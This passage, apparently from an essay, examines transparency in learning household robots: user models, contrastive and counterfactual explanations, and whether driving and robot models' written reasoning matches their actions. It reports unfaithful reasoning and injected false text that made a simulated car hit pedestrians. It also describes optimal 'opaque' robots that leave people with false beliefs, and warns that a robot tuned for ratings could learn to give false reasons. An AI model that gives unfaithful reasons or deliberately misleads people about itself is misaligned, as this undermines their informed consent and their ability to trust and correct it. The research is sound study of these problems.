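The medicine robot could use the same approach. The resident might enjoy hearing a cheerful sentence about each trip but keep guessing the next route wrong, while a small map on the tray helps her get it right. That would be a reason to show her the map. The robot would have to test her predictions now and then to find out which one helps her predict the route.

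### When the robot guesses what someone wants

Participants in Naples told the robot what they wanted. Many personalised robots infer this instead, and the case that adaptation makes a robot more transparent is weaker for them. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) use "customisation" for changes that a user explicitly specifies and "personalisation" for changes that a robot makes after inferring something about an individual. By these definitions, choosing "keep north" from a menu is close to customisation, which they consider potentially more transparent because the changes result directly from the user's decisions. At most, the Naples results support letting people set a robot's behaviour, and they can't be carried over to a robot that infers its user's preferences and adjusts by itself.

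A robot that infers preferences keeps a user model, a stored description of what a person likes, does or needs. The inference can be indirect. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a model receives several examples of a user's past behaviour, without labels for what the user wanted, and has to pick from a list the preference that matters for the current task. The examples may reflect different preferences, so the model also has to identify which are relevant.

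Suppose the resident shuts the living-room door on three cold afternoons. The robot could infer that she wants quiet, that she doesn't want it in the room, or that she is keeping the heat in. If it infers that she wants quiet, it might start delivering her evening medicine without announcing itself. She would notice the change but have no reason to connect it with shutting the door. Even if the robot had guessed her preference correctly, its behaviour would be harder to explain than if it had never adapted.

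The user model is another thing she has to track. When the robot changes its route, it may have revised its estimate of how quick the hall is or of what she likes. These call for different responses, because she can correct a wrong estimate of her preferences by telling the robot, while correcting a wrong estimate of the hall may take another trip.

Andriella and colleagues point out that mistakes in a user model can become self-confirming because people adjust to how a robot treats them. If the robot infers that the resident prefers to take her evening medicine at eight, she will probably be waiting in the bedroom at eight. The robot then records that she was there and becomes more confident in its inference. Its predictions seem accurate, so nothing prompts it to try seven o'clock, which might have suited her better. An observer would see that the two agree but could hardly tell which had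 adapted to the other.

People may nevertheless put more trust in a robot that adapts to them. *On the impact of robot personalization on human-robot interaction* (2024), a review, describes an experiment by Sebastian Schneider and colleagues in which robots led exercise sessions. People found a robot that chose the exercises for them warmer and more competent than one that let them choose, and they trusted it substantially more. Yet those who chose their own exercises were in a better position to know why they were doing them, which suggests that trust is not a reliable sign of transparency.

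### Other people in the room

A robot that follows a preference its user stated openly can still puzzle other people. The resident may have asked the medicine robot to pass her on the left, because she hears better on that side. A visitor who saw it keep right for the carer a minute earlier expects it to do so again. Following the request makes the robot more predictable to the resident but less consistent to others, who don't know about the request and may not know that the robot treats people differently.

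People in the same household may also want different things. The preference shield stores a single preferred action for each situation, so if the resident wants the robot in the hall and her husband wants it in the living room, it can satisfy only one of them. If it stores her preference, the robot would consistently do what he didn't ask for, and he could be in the same position as the participants whose robots ignored them.

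Explaining the behaviour to the visitor would reduce the confusion but might reveal something private. Andriella and colleagues warn that bystanders can infer a person's health, routines or preferences just by watching how a robot behaves towards that person. If the robot told the visitor why it had moved to the left, it would disclose the resident's hearing loss. The robot may also be collecting information about the visitor, since a robot that moves around a shared home observes people who never agreed to be modelled. In this case, the robot cannot fully suit the resident, protect her privacy and let the visitor know what is going on.

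### What designers can do about it

Most of these objections are to hidden preferences, so a designer can respond by letting people set the robot's style directly. In *PECAN* (2024), people adjusted how a robot carried out tasks such as placing a cup and pouring coffee, including how far it stayed from them. The interface was meant to give the same setting a similar effect in each task, so that people could reuse a style they liked for the cup when the robot poured coffee. Fourteen people rated it more intuitive than an earlier method (p < 0.01). Consistency across tasks helps transparency because people can apply what they learn from one task to another, though the ratings didn't measure how accurately participants could predict the robot's behavior.

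Settings have drawbacks as well. Andriella and colleagues note that settings take effort to use, which puts people without the time, confidence or technical knowledge at a disadvantage. Settings also stay the same until somebody changes them. The resident may need the robot to speak louder this winter than last, but she might not think to look for a menu.

A robot could instead make a guess and ask before acting on it: "You've shut this door three times. Shall I stay out of the living room?" The method in *Inferring the Unspoken* would suit this, because its model picks from a list of preferences already written in words. Involving people this way can preserve their control and make the adaptation easier to follow, according to Andriella and colleagues, but it slows the robot down, and people's answers may be inconsistent or change over time. It is also unclear whether people would keep answering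 after the first few weeks. A robot could ask only about guesses that would change something the resident relies on, and ask again when her behaviour no longer fits what it has inferred about her.

Andriella and colleagues recommend first deciding whether a robot needs to be personalised at all, and which parts of its behaviour should vary. The medicine robot could freely adapt the volume of its voice in the resident's bedroom, because that affects almost nobody else. The side on which it passes people in the hall affects everyone who walks there, so it would probably do better to keep to the same side for everyone, with an exception for the resident only if she needs one.

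## What can explanations add, and when do they mislead?

Anyone who notices that the medicine robot treats the resident differently from other people can ask it why. A robot that learns may have to explain why it took a particular action, why it now acts differently from before, and why it acts this way for this user. A person can get a true answer to one of these questions without learning anything about the others.

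### Three questions for one robot

Suppose the medicine robot makes one delivery each evening and earns a reward of 10, or 4 if it is delayed. No later rewards follow, the learning rate is 0.5, and exploration is off. Before Tuesday's delivery, its Q-values are 8 for the hall and 7 for the living room, so it takes the hall, where a laundry rack delays it. The error is 4 − 8 = −4, which lowers the hall's value to 6, so on Wednesday the robot takes the living room. It also enters the bedroom without its usual announcement, because the resident has turned its volume down on three evenings and it has inferred that she likes quiet.

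Two kinds of explanation can answer a question about a robot's action. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the robot took one action instead of another. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led the robot to act differently.

| Question | Contrastive answer | Counterfactual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you take the living room? | "I rated it 7 and the hall 6." | "If the living-room door had been shut, I would have taken the hall." |
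| Why have you stopped using the hall? | "I used to rate it higher, but a laundry rack held me up there on Tuesday." | "Without the rack, I would still have taken the hall on Wednesday." |
| Why don't you announce yourself to me? | "I announce myself to most people, but I think you like quiet in the evening." | "If you hadn't turned my volume down, I would have announced myself." |

To explain a single action truthfully, the robot needs a record of what it perceived, the values it held when it chose, and whether it was exploring. Its current values aren't enough, because they may have changed since the choice. If Wednesday's trip through the living room was also delayed, the living room's value would fall from 7 to 5.5, below the hall's 6, and the robot's table would no longer show why it went that way. If the robot had gone through the living room to explore, "I rated it higher" would be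 a false explanation.

To explain the change, the robot needs its old values and a dated log of what it experienced. It can then redo Tuesday's update with a reward of 10, which raises the hall's value to 9 and confirms that it would have used the hall on Wednesday. Friday is harder to explain because, in a week without the rack, the robot would have gone through the hall on Wednesday and Thursday, and it has no record of what it would have met there. A robot that uses a neural network would also need saved versions of its policy and a way to repeat the training without the trip in question.

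A robot's answer about a particular user depends on its user model. The robot has to store its beliefs about that user, the evidence for them, and how it would treat someone it had no information about.

### Explaining personalisation and personalising explanations

In the 2024 workshop paper *Personalising Explanations and Explaining Personalisation*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà propose using explanations to make personalised robots easier to understand, and personalisation to improve explanations.

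For the first of these aims, Love and colleagues would include the user's needs and preferences among the factors that an explanation algorithm searches for reasons. In their example, a user asks why a robot recommended exercising now rather than in the evening. The robot replies that it thinks the user prefers the morning, and that it would otherwise have suggested the evening. If asked why it thinks so, it can add that the user seems happier when exercising in the morning. In a preprint of the paper, they suggest using a causal model of the robot's decision-making, in which the robot could change one factor and work out what it would have done.

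The explanation of the belief is probably the most useful part for a robot that keeps learning, because the person can dispute it. For example, the person may be happier in the morning because their daughter visits then. If the robot had reported only the preference, the person could have told it that it was wrong, but not where its reasoning had gone wrong.

Love and colleagues divide the process of personalising explanations into four parts. The query interface determines how people ask questions and which ones they can ask, so a programmer might get debugging questions that a resident never sees. In query interpretation, the robot works out which contrast the person has in mind. "Why the living room?" could mean "Why not the hall?" or "Why did you go in when I asked you to keep out?" The robot then generates an explanation, choosing which factors to include and how much detail to give.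 Finally, it communicates the explanation, perhaps in words for the resident and as a diagram for an engineer. A robot could also adapt how often it explains itself without being asked.

One proposal for protecting privacy is that a robot might give explanations involving protected facts only to certain people. But withholding a fact can make the rest of the explanation misleading. Suppose the robot keeps quiet because the resident's medicine makes her drowsy, and a neighbour asks why. "It's evening" would be true, but it isn't the reason, and the neighbour would wrongly expect the robot to be quiet on evenings when the resident hasn't taken the medicine. "I can't tell you that" would avoid the false impression but reveal that there is something to hide. Answering counterfactual questions makes privacy especially hard to protect, because a neighbour could ask a series of "what if" questions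 and narrow down the cause.

Love and colleagues also warn against "over-personalising" explanations with unimportant factors. The resident might enjoy hearing that the robot passed her favourite chair, but if it changed its route because of the laundry rack, mentioning the chair would mislead her about what will change the route back.

The paper sets out research directions and tests neither proposal. The driving studies by Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues offer some support for the second proposal, but they did not test whether people understand a robot better when it explains what it has inferred about them.

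### The same detour with different reasons

An explanation can improve people's opinion of a robot without improving their understanding of it. Walker ran three online experiments that illustrate this, using videos of Kuri, a small wheeled robot. In each video, a man at a table asks Kuri to check one of eight boxes. Kuri drives to the box, tilts its head, beeps, and comes back to report the contents. In most videos it also checks something the man didn't ask about. Participants rated Kuri's competence and curiosity on five-point scales.

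The detours represent a kind of curiosity that researchers build into some learning robots as an internal reward for collecting new information. Kuri itself did not learn. Walker modelled the task with one reward for delivering the requested information, another for checking any box whose contents were still unknown, and a small penalty for each step. Value iteration, a planning method that finds the best action in every situation from a full description of the task, then produced a fixed policy for each setting of the rewards. Walker staged the videos to show the kinds of behaviour these policies produced.

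In the first experiment, 72 people rated the direct robot's competence at 4.30 and that of the detouring robots at between 3.46 and 3.67. They also found the detouring robots more curious, whether the extra box was near or far, but some thought the detour was a mistake. One participant couldn't tell whether the robot, Kuri, was reporting on the box the man had asked about or the last one it had looked into.

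Another 72 people saw a version in which the extra box turned out to be the one the man needed next. They rated the robot's competence at 3.79, compared with 3.56 when the detour had no visible benefit (p = 0.037), although Kuri behaved the same way in both versions. Kuri scored 3.82 when it detoured to a rubbish bin, perhaps because few people noticed the detour (only 13 mentioned the bin).

In the third experiment, 120 people each watched five versions, and in three of them Kuri said something about the detour.

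| Version | Competence | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| No detour | 4.36 | 2.80 |
| Detour without explanation | 3.42 | 3.98 |
| Detour, with a report of what was in the extra box | 3.53 | 4.10 |
| Detour explained by curiosity | 3.58 | 4.42 |
| Detour explained by usefulness | 3.76 | 4.23 |

Reporting the extra box's contents did not significantly raise the robot's competence ratings. Explaining the detour by usefulness or curiosity did, and usefulness raised them more (p = 0.016). Claiming usefulness recovered about a third of the drop in ratings that the detour had caused, and claiming curiosity recovered about a sixth. The robot behaved the same way in both versions, so people were giving higher ratings for the more agreeable reason.

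The explanation "I thought it would be useful" was arguably less accurate than "I was curious". Walker's model rewards the robot for getting information it doesn't have yet, whether or not anybody will need it. Curiosity is a fair description of that reward, but usefulness isn't part of the model. Participants couldn't have known this, though one still wrote that the curious robot "was honest in its reason for looking at the other box".

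The ratings support Walker's conclusion that explanations can soften the bad impression that exploration makes. The ratings don't show whether anyone understood the robot better, because the experiment didn't ask people to predict what it would do next. Someone who believed the wrong reason for the exploration, curiosity or usefulness, would make the wrong prediction. For example, a robot exploring out of curiosity would drive past a box whose contents it already knew, whereas one exploring to be useful might check the box again if the stock had probably changed.

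The result suggests a risk for robots that learn how to explain themselves. If the medicine robot adjusted its explanations to get better ratings, it could learn to claim that every detour was useful, even one caused by a faulty sensor.

### Do a robot's written reasons drive its actions?

Walker scripted Kuri's reasons, but many newer robot and driving models generate their own. Before each movement, they produce a chain of thought, a short text about what is in view and what to do next. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls such reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the model chose the action. To test faithfulness, researchers can change the text, keep the camera images the same, and see whether the movement changes to match.

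Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, examined DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm in household tasks. Most of the texts it generated stated an intention to grasp or release something. In the ten movement steps that followed, the gripper moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and hardly moved in 76.1%. Some of the cases where it hardly moved may not be failures, since the arm could still have been on its way to the object. The cases where the gripper moved are more worrying, because about 62% of those movements contradicted the text.

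The researchers then replaced or removed the text. Over 100 attempts, the arm succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. None of these differences was significant. Removing the text altered about a fifth of the gripper commands, but the changes didn't follow the text's meaning. A resident who read "I am putting the cup down" would have learned little about what the arm was going to do.

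Results for driving models are more mixed. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared what such models wrote with how they drove in a simulator. The text from one model, ORION, matched its speed changes in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. Yet when the researchers shuffled the words of a text that made ORION slow down, turning it into nonsense, the car slowed by almost the same amount. A text that only repeated the word "depicts" slowed it nearly twice as much. ORION's words and movements agreed because both responded to the same camera images, not because the reasons it gave produced the movements.

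In Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from the chip company NVIDIA, the words matched the car's movements less well but did influence them. When the researchers inserted text describing a stopped car while the road was empty, the vehicle covered 20 metres less in the first six seconds. They also placed obstacles on the simulated road and inserted a false statement that the way was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, and one in the middle of the road in three out of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false statement had no effect. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the simulator's images were unlike Alpamayo's training data, which probably made the model rely more on the text than it would on a real road.

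Designers therefore face a tradeoff in deciding whether the robot's actions should depend on the text. If the actions depend on it, the text is a better guide to why the robot acted, but a mistake in the text can cause an accident. If they don't, a mistake doesn't affect the driving but still misleads the passenger.

The same model can also be more reliable about some things than others. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) examined scenes where a model wrote that it would move left or right. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. The researchers judged direction by where the path ended, so a slight nudge to the left on a road that bends right could count as a contradiction. Even so, AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction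 in 187 of 202 scenes from a different set. This did not mean that AutoVLA's stated reasons guided its path, since deleting its text moved the path much more than reversing the text's meaning did.

Alpamayo 1.5 does better on speed, so a passenger might reasonably take "slowing for the pedestrian" more seriously than "moving left". Karnik and colleagues used a second model to detect and correct its faulty reasoning without changing the driving model. Collisions on difficult simulated routes fell from 15.3% to 10.7%.

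### Can training make the reasons truthful?

Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model to keep its description of the scene, its reasons and its path consistent with one another. On recorded drives in Germany, 61% of its outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43% for a model trained only to follow the right path. They then edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model responded properly in both words and path in about five scenes (7.6%), and Alpamayo 1.5 did so in about three (4.6%). With so few scenes, the experiment mainly shows that both models did badly.

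Foutter and colleagues also say that consistency doesn't prove faithfulness. A model could produce a sensible explanation that agrees with its path but compute the path in some other way. ORION and AutoVLA suggest that this can happen in practice.

Another approach is to make the robot follow its written plan. In *Do What You Say*, a 2025 paper that Karnik and colleagues describe, the robot considers several possible actions and selects one that matches the plan. This should make the plan a better forecast of what the robot will do, even if the plan wasn't the original reason for doing it. That may be enough for a resident who only wants to know where the robot is going.

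Makers who want the best performance may well choose models that act first and explain afterwards. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, a paper from the carmaker Li Auto, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first tested a model that reasons before it acts. Replacing its reasoning with an incorrect text cut its navigation score from 72% to 12%, so the meaning of the text mattered a great deal, unlike in DeepThinkVLA. They then trained models to choose the action first and explain it afterwards, and these performed better in both driving and robot manipulation. An explanation written after a decision can't have caused it. It can still be accurate, as a person's later account of a decision can be, but researchers can no longer test its accuracy by changing the text.

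### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

A listener could test an explanation of either kind by using it to predict what the system will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 language models. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guessed what the first would decide about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

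(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own decision-making that another model's explanations lack.

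Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run over four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

This evidence is encouraging, but the predictors were language models rather than people, and the decisions were answers to written questions. Still, the test suits a household robot, because the resident wants explanations that help her predict what the robot will do. If it goes through the living room because of the laundry rack, she should be able to work out what it will do once the rack is gone.

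All of these studies tested models with fixed policies, and the texts were about the scene in front of the model, so the resident would still have to allow for learning. A robot whose maker updated it overnight has no record of its old policy unless somebody has given it one. If she asked why the robot had stopped using the hall, a language model without that record could still produce a fluent answer, and she would have no way to tell whether it was true.

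The maker could catch some false answers by making the change that a counterfactual explanation describes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, applies this check to language models by making the stated edit to the input and seeing whether the model's answer flips. An engineer could shut the living-room door in a simulation and see whether a copy of the medicine robot takes the hall. To check the explanation of the changed route, the engineer would restore the version from before Tuesday's delivery and repeat the learning without the delay. To check the explanation of the silence, the engineer would delete the copy's belief that the resident likes quiet. If the copy still enters the bedroom without announcing itself, the robot has given the resident the wrong reason.

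## When is transparency worth pursuing?

Checking a robot's reasons on a copy of the robot takes time and money, as do displays, questions and update notices. A maker might pay for these because they help people do something better, or because the maker owes people the information whatever they do with it.

### A means or a duty

Walker treats transparency mostly as a means to other ends. It can help people judge how far to trust a robot, work alongside it, and repair or change it. Safety sometimes depends on it too. An engineer can prove that a robot never exceeds a certain acceleration without knowing anything about people. But any estimate of how likely the robot is to hit someone relies on assumptions about how that person will move, and these are more likely to hold if the person knows where the robot is going. *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (2025)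 describes a meat-cutting robot that uses lights to signal uncertainty and anomalies, and a screen to show its planned cuts. Transparency can also improve teaching. In one case, displays stopped people from "correcting" a robot arm towards the wrong chair leg.

Felzmann and colleagues base a duty of transparency on autonomy, people's opportunity to deal with their surroundings on their own terms. A person can use a robot on her own terms only if she gives informed consent. Following the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress, they hold that she must be capable of consenting, must not be coerced, and must actively agree. Somebody must also tell her about the risks, costs and benefits in a form she can understand, and give her a chance to understand them. Ticking a box under long, vague terms and conditions doesn't meet this standard. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* makes a related argument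 about algorithms that help decide on bail, diagnoses and job applications.

Learning makes consent harder to obtain. A resident who agreed to a robot that carries medicine through the hall has not agreed to one that tracks which doors she shuts. Her consent could cover later changes only if she knew that the robot would keep learning, what it would learn from and how far it might change. The duty to be transparent therefore applies to the learning process as well as to the robot's current policy.

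### When disclosure helps nobody perform better

Suppose the maker uses recordings from the resident's flat to train other people's robots. Telling her won't improve her deliveries, and she may not want to do anything about it. The maker therefore has no reason to tell her if transparency is only a means to better performance. But if transparency is a duty, the maker must tell her, because she can't consent to something she doesn't know about.

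*Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) describes an experiment with kiosk robots in which a transparent interface made no significant difference to what people did about their privacy, but they were more satisfied with it. A designer who wanted people to guard their data better would consider the interface a failure, but offering it could still have been a way to respect people's right to decide.

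Felzmann and colleagues concede that the evidence of benefits to users is mixed and that transparency can reduce trust. Losing trust is harmful if the robot deserved it, but that hardly justifies hiding something that would have made people trust the robot less. The duty is also limited, because consent requires only the information that bears on a person's choice. For the resident, that includes the recordings but not the Q-values. A maker cannot fulfil the duty just by publishing everything. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2020) stress in *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* that the audience has to receive and understand the information.

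### A model in which hiding information helps

The conflict is sharper when a team does better because the robot withholds information. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) shows that this can happen even when the person and the robot have exactly the same goal.

In their model, the robot has a hidden type, such as "capable" or "confused". The person knows the possible types and has a belief, which assigns a probability to each. At every step, the person and the robot act at the same time and receive the same reward. The person then updates the belief using Bayes' rule, so a type becomes more probable if it was more likely than the others to act as the robot just did. An observer can infer a robot's objective from its path in much the same way.

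The best actions are those that maximise the value of the situation s and the belief b together:

V(s, b) = r(s) + max Σ b(θ) · V(s′, b′)

The sum is over the types θ, and the maximum is over the person's action and one action for each type of robot. Since the formula includes the value of the next belief b′, an action can be worth taking for what the person learns from it. Sagheb and colleagues call a robot opaque if the person ends up with the same belief whichever type the robot is.

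In the simplest example, a person and a robot share control of a position on a line from 0 to 2. After five steps, they earn 1 point if they are at the near block (0), 2 points if they are at the far block (2), and nothing anywhere else. The person can move 0.2 in either direction or stay put. A capable robot can move 0.1 in either direction, but a confused one can only move 0.1 to the left. They start at 0.6, and the person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

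If both go left, they reach the near block in two steps and earn 1 point, whatever the robot's type. To reach the far block, both have to move right on all five steps.

A person who updates quickly can expect a higher score from moving right first than from going left. A capable robot also moves right, which a confused robot can't do, so she learns the robot's type at once. If it is capable, they are at 0.9 and continue to the far block for 2 points. If it is confused, they are at 0.7 and still have time to go back to the near block for 1 point. With a 0.2 chance that the robot is capable, the expected score is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, compared with a certain 1 point for going left.

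Now suppose her belief shifts by only 0.1 per step. After the same opening with a capable robot, she puts the chance that it is capable at 0.3. Continuing to the far block seems worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points, so she turns back for the near one. If the robot kept pulling right, her belief would end at 0.5 and they would score nothing. Its signal gained them nothing and could have lost them a point, so a capable robot may as well go left from the start, as a confused one would.

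For this starting point and a person who updates gradually, Sagheb and colleagues report a solution in which both types go left. In simulations with many starting points, opaque behaviour was optimal more often when the person learned slowly, forgot what the robot had done, or interacted with it for only a few steps. In very short interactions, it was sometimes optimal even when the person learned as fast as possible.

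In this example, the opaque robot withholds information and also leaves the person certain that it is confused, even if it is capable. The team has its point, but she never agreed to be left with a false belief that she might act on later.

### What happened with real people

Sagheb and colleagues tested opaque and transparent robots in two studies. The transparent robot received a bonus for actions that revealed its type, while the opaque one followed the policy that was best for the team according to the model. In the online study, 30 people shared control of a simulated car with the robot for three steps at a time as the car passed another car, turned or parked. They scored higher with the opaque robot overall (p < 0.05), and in the passing and turning tasks.

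Thirteen people each built eight towers in person with a robot arm that could lift either any block or only the small ones. The person and robot gained 0.5 points when they chose the same block and lost 0.5 when they didn't, and each taller block added 0.1.

| | Opaque robot | Transparent robot |
|---|---|---|
| People identified its type | 48% of the time | 75% of the time |
| Team reward | Higher (p < 0.001) | Lower |
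| Preference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

People were no better than chance at telling what the opaque robot could do, yet they worked better with it. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that its consistency helped, because it chose the same block whatever its type. This made its next action easier to predict, even though people knew less about its abilities. The scoring also favoured this robot, since matching a partner's block mattered far more than using a taller one.

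Neither study compared fast and slow learners, so only the simulations support the claim about learning speed. The statistical tests also treated repeated trials by the same person as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Still, the studies show that people can score higher with a robot that hides its type, at least in short tasks where coordination matters most.

The robot in the model also has no way to reveal its type except through its actions. A label on the arm reading "lifts small blocks only" would reveal it without taking time from the task. A designer could therefore fulfil the duty to inform by telling people beforehand what the robot can do, and still let it move in whatever way suits the team.

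### When the hidden type changes

Sagheb and colleagues keep the robot's type fixed throughout an interaction, but a learning robot may start out confused and become capable, which makes old evidence less informative. Suppose the person gives the robot a 5% chance of being capable, and a confused robot has a 30% chance of learning the skill overnight. By morning, she should raise her estimate to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3, or about 34%, without having seen the robot do anything.

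A person who doesn't account for a robot's learning would have trouble recognizing its new skills. If an opaque robot has left her certain that it is confused, she assigns zero probability to its being capable, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. She would need to hear about the new skill in some other way or doubt her old conclusion.

Whether the robot should demonstrate a new skill depends on how long the change will last. If the demonstration loses the team 2 points and the knowledge gains them 0.5 points on each later delivery, the team recovers the loss after four deliveries, but ends up with fewer points if the robot changes again after three. In a home, a series of short deliveries amounts to one long interaction, which favours transparency. A robot that learned to maximise the reward from each delivery separately would miss this benefit and might become opaque without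 anyone intending it.

### The costs of disclosure

*Designing Intent* (2025), a framework for robots in industrial workplaces, warns that each additional piece of information demands attention, and that too much or badly timed information can cause distraction, annoyance or distrust. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), Belsare, Karimi and colleagues examined how much a robot should show. Their 25 participants steered a robot arm with a game controller while the robot guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. When the robot showed or announced its guess, its goal agreed better with theirs and they made fewer corrections. Showing its confidence in every candidate object brought no consistent further benefit.

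People's preferences depended on the task. When they put groceries on shelves, 52% preferred the screen that showed all the candidates and 24% the one that showed only the best guess. In a more cluttered recycling task, the figures were 16% and 48%. The same person may therefore want less detail in tasks where the robot has more to be uncertain about.

Disclosure can also delay the start of a task. *Bridging the Awareness Gap* (2026) reports that when home robots confirmed requests and described their progress, they took 50 seconds to start instead of 33. The total time did not differ significantly, because they then carried out the task faster. But the robots may have had more trouble grasping objects in the comparison condition, so this result doesn't show that the explanations made them faster.

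Exaggerated movement has diminishing returns. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), moderate exaggeration reduced people's steering effort about as much as strong exaggeration, which some participants found too assertive. In Walker's experiment, 144 people judged the paths of a simulated robot vacuum cleaner. Some paths were up to 12 times less efficient than the most efficient one, to make the robot look competent, curious or broken. Less efficient paths made the robot look more broken when that was the aim, but tended to make it look less competent when the aim was to look competent.

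Greater transparency doesn't guarantee well-judged trust either. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) examined what people did when a family healthcare robot contradicted someone's memory. They tended to follow the robot whether it communicated with low or high transparency, often even when they suspected a malfunction. Disclosure can also create false impressions. Felzmann and colleagues cite Kerstin Fischer's warning that people who learn about a robot's advanced abilities assume it has the simpler ones too. A resident who hears the medicine robot explain a detour in fluent sentences might assume it would notice an empty pill box.

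Fischer also objects that transparency can destroy the illusion that robots resemble people, an illusion that helps interactions run smoothly. This is a real drawback if the aim is smooth interaction. But it is a weak objection to the duty to inform, because a person who relies on an illusion isn't deciding for herself.

Where privacy is concerned, how transparent a maker should be depends on who receives the information. The maker can have a duty to tell the resident what the robot records while keeping her health and habits private from the neighbours.

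### Disclosure on request

Letting people ask for explanations can reduce these drawbacks. Felzmann and colleagues recommend giving users options for how they engage with the information, and *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) proposes matching the depth and timing of that information to the phase of the task and the user's expertise. A resident could then ignore the robot's explanations for weeks and ask for one when a detour puzzles her.

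Explaining only when the user asks works for details but not for consent, because she won't ask about recordings she doesn't know exist. The maker should tell her at the start what the robot records, whether it will keep learning and what may change, and tell her again if any of this changes. The robot's reasons for a particular turn can wait until she asks, unless the turn creates a danger.

### Transparency as a separate layer

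Walker proposes to reduce the work for makers by adding transparency on top of a robot's existing behaviour. The designer programs the behaviour as usual. Someone then annotates it with meanings that the program lacks, such as "this pause means the robot is waiting for a tray", and sets limits, such as no speech at night. While the robot works, a program called a runtime selects what to communicate and how. For example, it could use the microphone to detect that a room is too noisy for speech and switch to a light.

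The experiment by Belsare and colleagues shows that such a layer can help, since they added the displays without changing how the robot inferred goals or moved. Felzmann and colleagues, by contrast, want designers to plan for transparency from the start. The disagreement matters most for learned behaviour. Belsare's layer worked because the system already calculated an explicit guess about the person's goal, along with a confidence score. A neural network that turns camera images directly into movements may contain no such guess to display.

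Walker accepts that the more a robot relies on uninterpretable components, the less any automatic approach can do. One response is to work with the robot's recordings instead of its network. In a test with 12 people who reviewed failures of a warehouse picking robot, software suggested what had gone wrong and highlighted the relevant moments. People identified 74% of the problems with this help, compared with 59% without it (p = 0.009), and precision did not fall. Some found the suggestions hard to verify because the software used data that the screen didn't show. Such software can help an engineer find the moment when a grasp failed, but it may not reveal why the policy chose that grasp.

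Learning can also make annotations go out of date. Walker studied only behaviour that stayed the same, and says that future layers will have to detect when they no longer fit the robot's behaviour, then fall back on simpler messages or ask for new annotations. The medicine robot's layer could detect this by comparing its announcements with the robot's later movements. If it named the right route on 98 of 100 trips before an update but on only 6 of 10 afterwards, it should stop announcing routes until someone corrects it.

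That check works for forecasts but not for reasons. A layer could announce the right route every day and give a false reason for it, and the resident would notice only when something changed, as with the robot that steered by the carpet.

A separate layer can report some facts about learning without interpreting the network, provided the maker gives it access to the relevant records. For example, it can report that the robot installed a new policy last night, that learning is switched on, or that the resident's corrections will count only in the next version. For learned behaviour, such a layer is therefore better suited to announcing changes and checking forecasts than to giving reasons. If people need true reasons, the maker has to design the robot to choose its actions using something it can report, such as an explicit goal.
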